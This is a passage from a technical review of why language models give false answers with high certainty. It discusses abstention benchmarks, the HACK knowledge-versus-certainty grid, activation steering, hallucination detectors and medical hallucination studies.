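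Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In an earlier set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67 per cent, which implies that it answered about 24 per cent of questions wrongly, twice the figure for Fable 5.2. Easier questions probably do not explain the improvement, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

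Such figures also depend on what counts as declining. A model may deny a question's premise, for instance by replying that the thing asked about doesn't exist. In *DeclineCraft*, such denials made up 32.4 per cent of responses to questions that models couldn't answer without looking something up, and 9 of 14 model families denied the premise more often than they abstained. The questions came from real pages, so many of these denials were probably false. Counting them as abstentions would make some models look more cautious than they are.

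A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model should have declined. Leaving aside partial answers, Fable 5.2 was right on about 87 per cent of the questions it attempted (79 out of 91). If it had been 87 per cent certain of each answer, its best policy under the benchmark's scoring would have been to attempt them all, even though about 12 answers would be wrong. Identifying the avoidable errors would require knowing how certain the model was of each answer, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

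## False answers given with high certainty

A model can put nearly all of its probability on a false answer. These confident errors don't fit the usual explanation of hallucination, which is that the model is uncertain.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines hallucinations as "confident errors", meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. This definition concerns wording, so it includes errors the model was very unsure about, such as "He was born on 3 July" when that date had a probability of 0.05. False answers are harder to detect by measuring certainty when the model assigns them a high probability or gives them in most repeated attempts.

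### Where confident errors come from

A model sometimes gives a false answer with high certainty because it learned a falsehood as fact. Suppose nine in ten pages about the Great Wall of China repeat the myth that it is visible from the Moon. A model calibrated to those pages will give the myth a probability of about 0.9, and the entropy will be only 0.47 bits. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not cover these errors because it assumes that the training text is true.

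A model can also draw a wrong inference from correct information. Suppose a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, Gemini was wrong 3.6 per cent of the time, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent.

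Finally, something in the prompt can override an answer that the model knows. Asked to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, a model may read that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity and still answer "Einstein", because the theory and the name appear together so often. Hu and colleagues express this as a contest between two associations:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (f_wrong × c_wrong) / (f_right × c_right)

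Here f is how common an association is in the training text, and c is how strongly it points to its answer. If the wrong association is nine times as common and both point equally strongly, the wrong answer gets a probability of about 0.9. However, the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the word "not". The derivation describes this kind of failure but doesn't explain why models usually avoid it.

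### The grid of knowledge and certainty

Researchers have to find out what a model knows before they can tell whether it gave a false answer despite knowing the right one or because it didn't know it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort false answers by whether the model knows the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. Their earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only confident errors about facts the model knew.

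The grid below applies their four categories to a TriviaQA question about Greenland's national animal, the polar bear. The probabilities are invented.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | "Certainty misalignment": it normally answers "polar bear", but after a change of prompt it gives "Arctic fox" 0.95 | "Hesitation": it normally answers "polar bear", but after a change of prompt it gives "Arctic fox" 0.45 and "polar bear" 0.40 |
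| The model lacks the answer | "Uninformed guess": it gives "Arctic fox" 0.95 | "Informed hedging": it gives "Arctic fox" 0.25 and divides the rest among other animals |

Two of the names are misleading. An "uninformed guess" may be a falsehood that the model learned from thousands of pages, and "informed hedging" is a false answer, which the model may state without hedging. The grid has no clear place for wrong inferences, because the experiments used short factual questions that need little reasoning.

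### Six answers to each question

The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. After three worked examples, each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as missing if none did.

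| Questions | All six right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65–67% | 3–4% | 29–32% |
| Natural Questions | 31–35% | 5% | 60–64% |

They set aside the small middle group and asked the known questions again with new text before them, using greedy decoding and one worked example. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, while others used a persona, such as a nervous speaker or an elderly grandmother. "Realistic" prompts included ordinary requests for help. The last kind described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a test.

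The table shows how often the three models now gave a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly six times.

| New opening text | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instructions to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Llama, for instance, changed its answer about Greenland from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" when prompted for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. Mistral changed its answer about the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

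The Alice and Bob prompt is a doubtful test by itself. It contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes Bob as the weaker student and tells him to guess, so a wrong answer could be accurate role-play. But the error rates were nearly as high when the prompt required accuracy, so role-play can't explain most of the result.

The models also mostly made errors on different questions. On facts that two models both knew, only 9 to 16 per cent of their errors were shared. When one model was given two kinds of opening text, 29 to 47 per cent of its errors occurred with both. If the errors came from questions that confuse everyone, different models would have shared more of them.

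### Steering as a check on the test

Simhi and colleagues then checked whether their six-answer test had separated facts the model stores from facts it lacks. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it answers. Steering adds no outside information, so it should correct more errors when the model already stores the right answer.

They averaged the internal activations behind correct answers (F) and those behind false ones (H), and used the difference to alter the activations for a new question (E):

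E′ = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers applied the push to 48 attention heads, the units that copy information between positions in the text. They computed separate directions for errors about known facts and errors about missing facts, and tested them on questions left out of training.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors about known facts and 5 to 7 per cent of errors about missing facts. The gap appeared in all three models and with all four kinds of opening text. For Gemma with realistic prompts, steering corrected 21.2 per cent of errors about known facts and 4.7 per cent of errors about missing facts.

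This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but it can't show whether a model knew any particular fact. Steering failed to correct at least 79 per cent of the errors about supposedly known facts. It also corrected some errors about supposedly missing facts, which the models may have stored after all. If the right answer was almost as probable as the wrong one in the supposedly known group, steering might restore it more often there even if the steering direction had little to do with truth.

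### What the 9 to 43 per cent is a share of

*HACK* reports that high-certainty errors make up 9 to 43 per cent of wrong answers to questions where the model has the relevant knowledge. The figures exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, so they don't give the share of all hallucinations.

On Natural Questions, base Mistral had the knowledge to answer 31 per cent of the questions. It got 9.2 per cent of those wrong under realistic prompts, and 39.6 per cent of those errors had high certainty, as measured by probability. Multiplying the three rates (0.31 × 0.092 × 0.396) gives about 1.1 per cent of all the questions. On TriviaQA the figure is about 0.6 per cent. Both figures are approximate because the rates come from slightly different sets of prompts. They are far below 43 per cent, but one such error in 100 questions is still a lot for a system that millions of people consult.

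The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. The table gives the share of Mistral's errors about known facts that counted as certain by each measure.

| Measure | Base model, TriviaQA | Base model, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
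|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between the top two | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

All of these numbers depend on where the researchers drew the line between certain and uncertain. They chose the threshold T that made this total as small as possible:

wrong answers with certainty above T + right answers with certainty below T

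The threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than the natural mixture would have. Even so, when right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, some wrong answers will normally fall above it.

The threshold for counting an answer as certain can also be quite low. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, the threshold for base Mistral was 0.5, so a wrong answer with a first-token probability of 0.51 would count as certain. The result for the instruction-tuned version is more convincing, because about a fifth of its errors about known facts had a probability of 0.9 or more.

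A probability of 0.9 on the first token may not mean the model is certain of its answer. When asked for the name of a solid with five flat faces, Gemma changed from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". If both words begin with the same token, that token's probability doesn't show which word the model is more likely to produce. Semantic entropy avoids this problem and gave much lower figures for the base model, though not for the instruction-tuned one.

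The paper's version of semantic entropy has a quirk of its own. It averages the negative logarithms of the meanings' probabilities without weighting them:

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(c | x)

C is the number of meanings found. Two meanings with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 score 3.3 bits by this formula, while an even split scores 1 bit. One stray sample can therefore make a nearly unanimous answer look uncertain, so the measure may miss some confident errors.

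These errors also tend to recur, which is better evidence that they are real. On Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under two different realistic prompts overlapped by 26 to 41 per cent on average when the researchers measured certainty by probability, and by 13 to 27 per cent when they used semantic entropy. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4 to 14 per cent, so the recurrence isn't pure noise. It doesn't point to a special mechanism, though, because a model that gives a wrong answer high probability under one prompt is likely to do the same under another.

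### Does the test measure knowledge?

Six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and one wrong answer 0.8. The greedy answer will be wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.059, so all five samples will also be wrong about 74 per cent of the time. The test would therefore usually classify this fact as missing. Hidden knowledge is even harder to detect, because Gekhman and colleagues found that the right answer may not appear even in 1,000 samples.

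Six right answers are not conclusive either. If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 and a single rival has 0.3, the model passes the test 43 per cent of the time, but a small change in the prompt could make the rival more likely. Under the earlier definition, knowledge gaps include facts that the model stores too weakly to give reliably, so some errors in the "known" half of the grid belong in the other half.

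To test how stable their classification was, the researchers varied the temperature, the number and length of answers and the worked examples. On average, 92 to 94 per cent of questions stayed in the same category. The other 6 to 8 per cent moved, which is about as large as the effect they were studying. Removing the worked examples altogether lowered the share that stayed in the same category to about 80 per cent. Since the second stage used one example instead of three, part of the 3 to 14 per cent may come from that change and not from the new opening text.

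Exact matching adds a smaller error. Of 40 supposed hallucinations that the researchers read, one was essentially correct.

Weak storage poorly explains the most certain errors, because a weakly stored fact should leave the probabilities spread out, as in the "hesitation" cell. If a model answers correctly six times and then gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the new prompt has probably done more than expose a weak memory. The six correct answers are also stronger evidence of knowledge than the first-token probabilities used by Yeom and colleagues, since the model has actually produced the right answer. However, this pattern shows a source of error that can occur with high certainty, so it doesn't establish competing predictions as a separate cause of low certainty.

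### Larger and newer models

All the models in both papers date from 2024. The largest, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was about as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied nine sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, up to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much less common, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a greater share of those errors were self-consistent.

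A model can give the same answer in every sample at this temperature without being extremely certain of it. If a wrong answer had a probability of 0.8 and its only rival had 0.2, every sample would give the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The researchers also didn't test whether the models knew the right answers, so the errors include both falsehoods the models had learned and cases where something overrode what they knew.

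Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If these errors mostly came from myths that are common on the web, two models trained on much the same web should share more of them. The larger model probably also knew more of the answers, which would reduce the overlap. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest both misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training.

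The closest test on newer models is the other half of the study by Hu and colleagues. They wrote 2,925 short descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They asked eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models which of the two scientists matched. Separate questions tested each model's knowledge of the relevant facts about both scientists.

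Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the models saw only the candidates' names. The models made many of these errors even when they had answered the separate questions correctly, so small models from 2024 are not the only ones that make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. The rates aren't comparable with the 3 to 14 per cent, because recalling facts about two people and comparing them is harder than repeating a known answer. They also don't measure how certain the models were.

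### Which detector would catch the error?

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies errors by agreement between samples and token-level confidence rather than by knowledge, which is harder to observe. For each combination of agreement and confidence, it predicts which detectors can catch the errors. The detectors include measures of agreement, measures of token probability, and a "judge", a language model that rates whether an answer is correct.

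| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: agreement or a judge | Entrenched: only a judge, which must come from another developer |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: all three | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

In "Drift", a model gives different answers to the same question, each with high confidence. This is possible only when the confidence score isn't the probability of the answer itself, since two different answers can't both have a probability above 0.5. For Llama 3 8B's trivia answers, the score was the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer, and the dividing line between high and low confidence was 0.996.

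Chauhan tested the taxonomy on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 15 detectors and 500 questions from each of four datasets. On TriviaQA, the best detector for Llama had an AUROC of 0.844, but the best for GPT-4o and Gemini reached only 0.675 and 0.670. We would expect this gap if better models' remaining errors are more often entrenched.

The test of the cells themselves is weaker. As predicted, questions about popular subjects mostly fell in the entrenched cell (53 to 87 per cent), and questions about rare ones fell most often in confabulation (38 to 50 per cent). But the groups add up to 499 of the 500 questions, so these shares evidently include right answers. Right answers also tend to be consistent and likely, and models know more about popular subjects, so the pattern could appear even if there were no entrenched errors.

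For rare subjects, about 30 per cent of answers from GPT-4o and Gemini are false but given with high certainty. Chauhan explains that when a model is asked for an obscure person's occupation, it sometimes repeats a common answer such as "politician". The model can be certain of this wrong answer without having learned anything false about the person, because it has learned what usually follows such a question.

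### The "universal blind spot"

*DECK* claims that all three families of detector fail on what it calls knowledge-gap questions, which were 500 questions that nobody can answer, from a dataset called SelfAware. The three models gave what the paper counts as confident fabrications 88 to 93 per cent of the time. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.587 for Llama and 0.528 for the other two models, and 13 of the 15 detectors did worse than chance for GPT-4o.

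The only correct response to these questions is to admit uncertainty, unlike the knowledge gaps discussed earlier, where a right answer exists and the model lacks it. The AUROC therefore measures how well a detector separates answers from refusals. A detector could fail this test and still be good at telling true statements from false ones. The task also hardly needs a detector, because a reader can see whether a response is a refusal.

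The grading was also crude. A response counted as correct only if it matched a listed phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", so a sensible reply that set out several theories could count as a fabrication. Such mistakes would push every detector's measured performance towards chance.

The claim that the fabrications were repeatable has a further problem. The method measured consistency for GPT-4o and Gemini by exact word-for-word agreement. This was zero for every response, but the method still put all of the responses in the high-consistency half of the grid. Llama's result is more informative because its consistency measure worked. Of its responses, 62 per cent were in the entrenched cell and 27 per cent were in drift.

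The network's activations may still help detect false answers given with high certainty. A linear classifier on Llama's final layer did no better than chance, but one on layer 8 had an AUROC of 0.63. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 remained above chance after a correction for multiple tests.

Many newer models decline more often, which should make the problem smaller. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when a question was beyond their knowledge. The rate was 98 to 99 per cent for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but 3 to 4 per cent for the small GPT-5 models. Claude models averaged 11 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was as low as 10 per cent. These questions had answers, so the results don't replicate the SelfAware test, but they suggest that a failure rate near 90 per cent is typical of older models.

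### Wrong inferences in medicine

A medical study provides some evidence on how often errors come from reasoning. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians examine models' responses to case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning and searching for information reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The physicians traced 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes in reasoning about cause or time rather than to missing knowledge.

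*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a mistake of this kind. Models attributed a patient's cough to an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug well known to cause dry cough, even though the cough began before the patient took the drug. They had the correct medical fact and dates but answered from the familiar association, much as in the car wash example.

The 64 to 72 per cent figure probably can't be applied to medical questions in general. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, recommends caution because the finding comes from a single study and dataset. Case reports also supply most of the facts about the patient, so the errors a model can make on tasks based on them are mainly errors in reasoning.

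In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions and hallucinated on 42, mostly by giving wrong advice on doses or inventing drug interactions. When the researchers supplied the relevant drug information, it hallucinated on only 10, so missing or unrecalled knowledge must have caused most of the original errors. Eight of the remaining 10 errors involved drug interactions, mainly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

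Neither result shows how certain the models were. A wrong inference can produce a confident error, but physicians' labels can't reveal how many did.

### What certainty-based detectors can catch

A detector that measures certainty should catch only the errors that make a model's probabilities spread out. Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing detectors on errors with and without this spread, using four models and two sets of questions. The ranges below are AUROCs.

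| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier, plus one on a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

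Semantic entropy had to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected errors that showed no variation in meaning. Classifiers trained on the network's activations lose some accuracy on these errors but still work, which suggests that many confident errors leave some trace in the activations. The classifiers may still miss falsehoods the model has learned, which Yax and colleagues argue can look like true beliefs inside the network.

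In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found the same order when they measured the share of high-certainty errors about known facts that each method prevented. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer did worst, methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and classifiers trained on the model's activations did best. Adding extra examples of these errors to a classifier's training data improved its score by only 1 to 5 per cent.

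The table also helps explain why detectors look worse on stronger models. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. If 30 per cent of errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.7 × 0.92, or 0.80. If that share rose to 60 per cent because the model made fewer varying errors, the overall AUROC would fall to 0.68, even though the model would be more accurate and the detector unchanged.

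A second model can catch some of a model's confident errors, because different models tend to make different ones. When Tan and colleagues used the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B to check answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations. A second model won't help with a myth that both have learned, or a fact that has changed since both were trained. Catching those errors takes a source outside the models, and a system that looks things up only when it is uncertain won't consult one when it is confident in a false answer.
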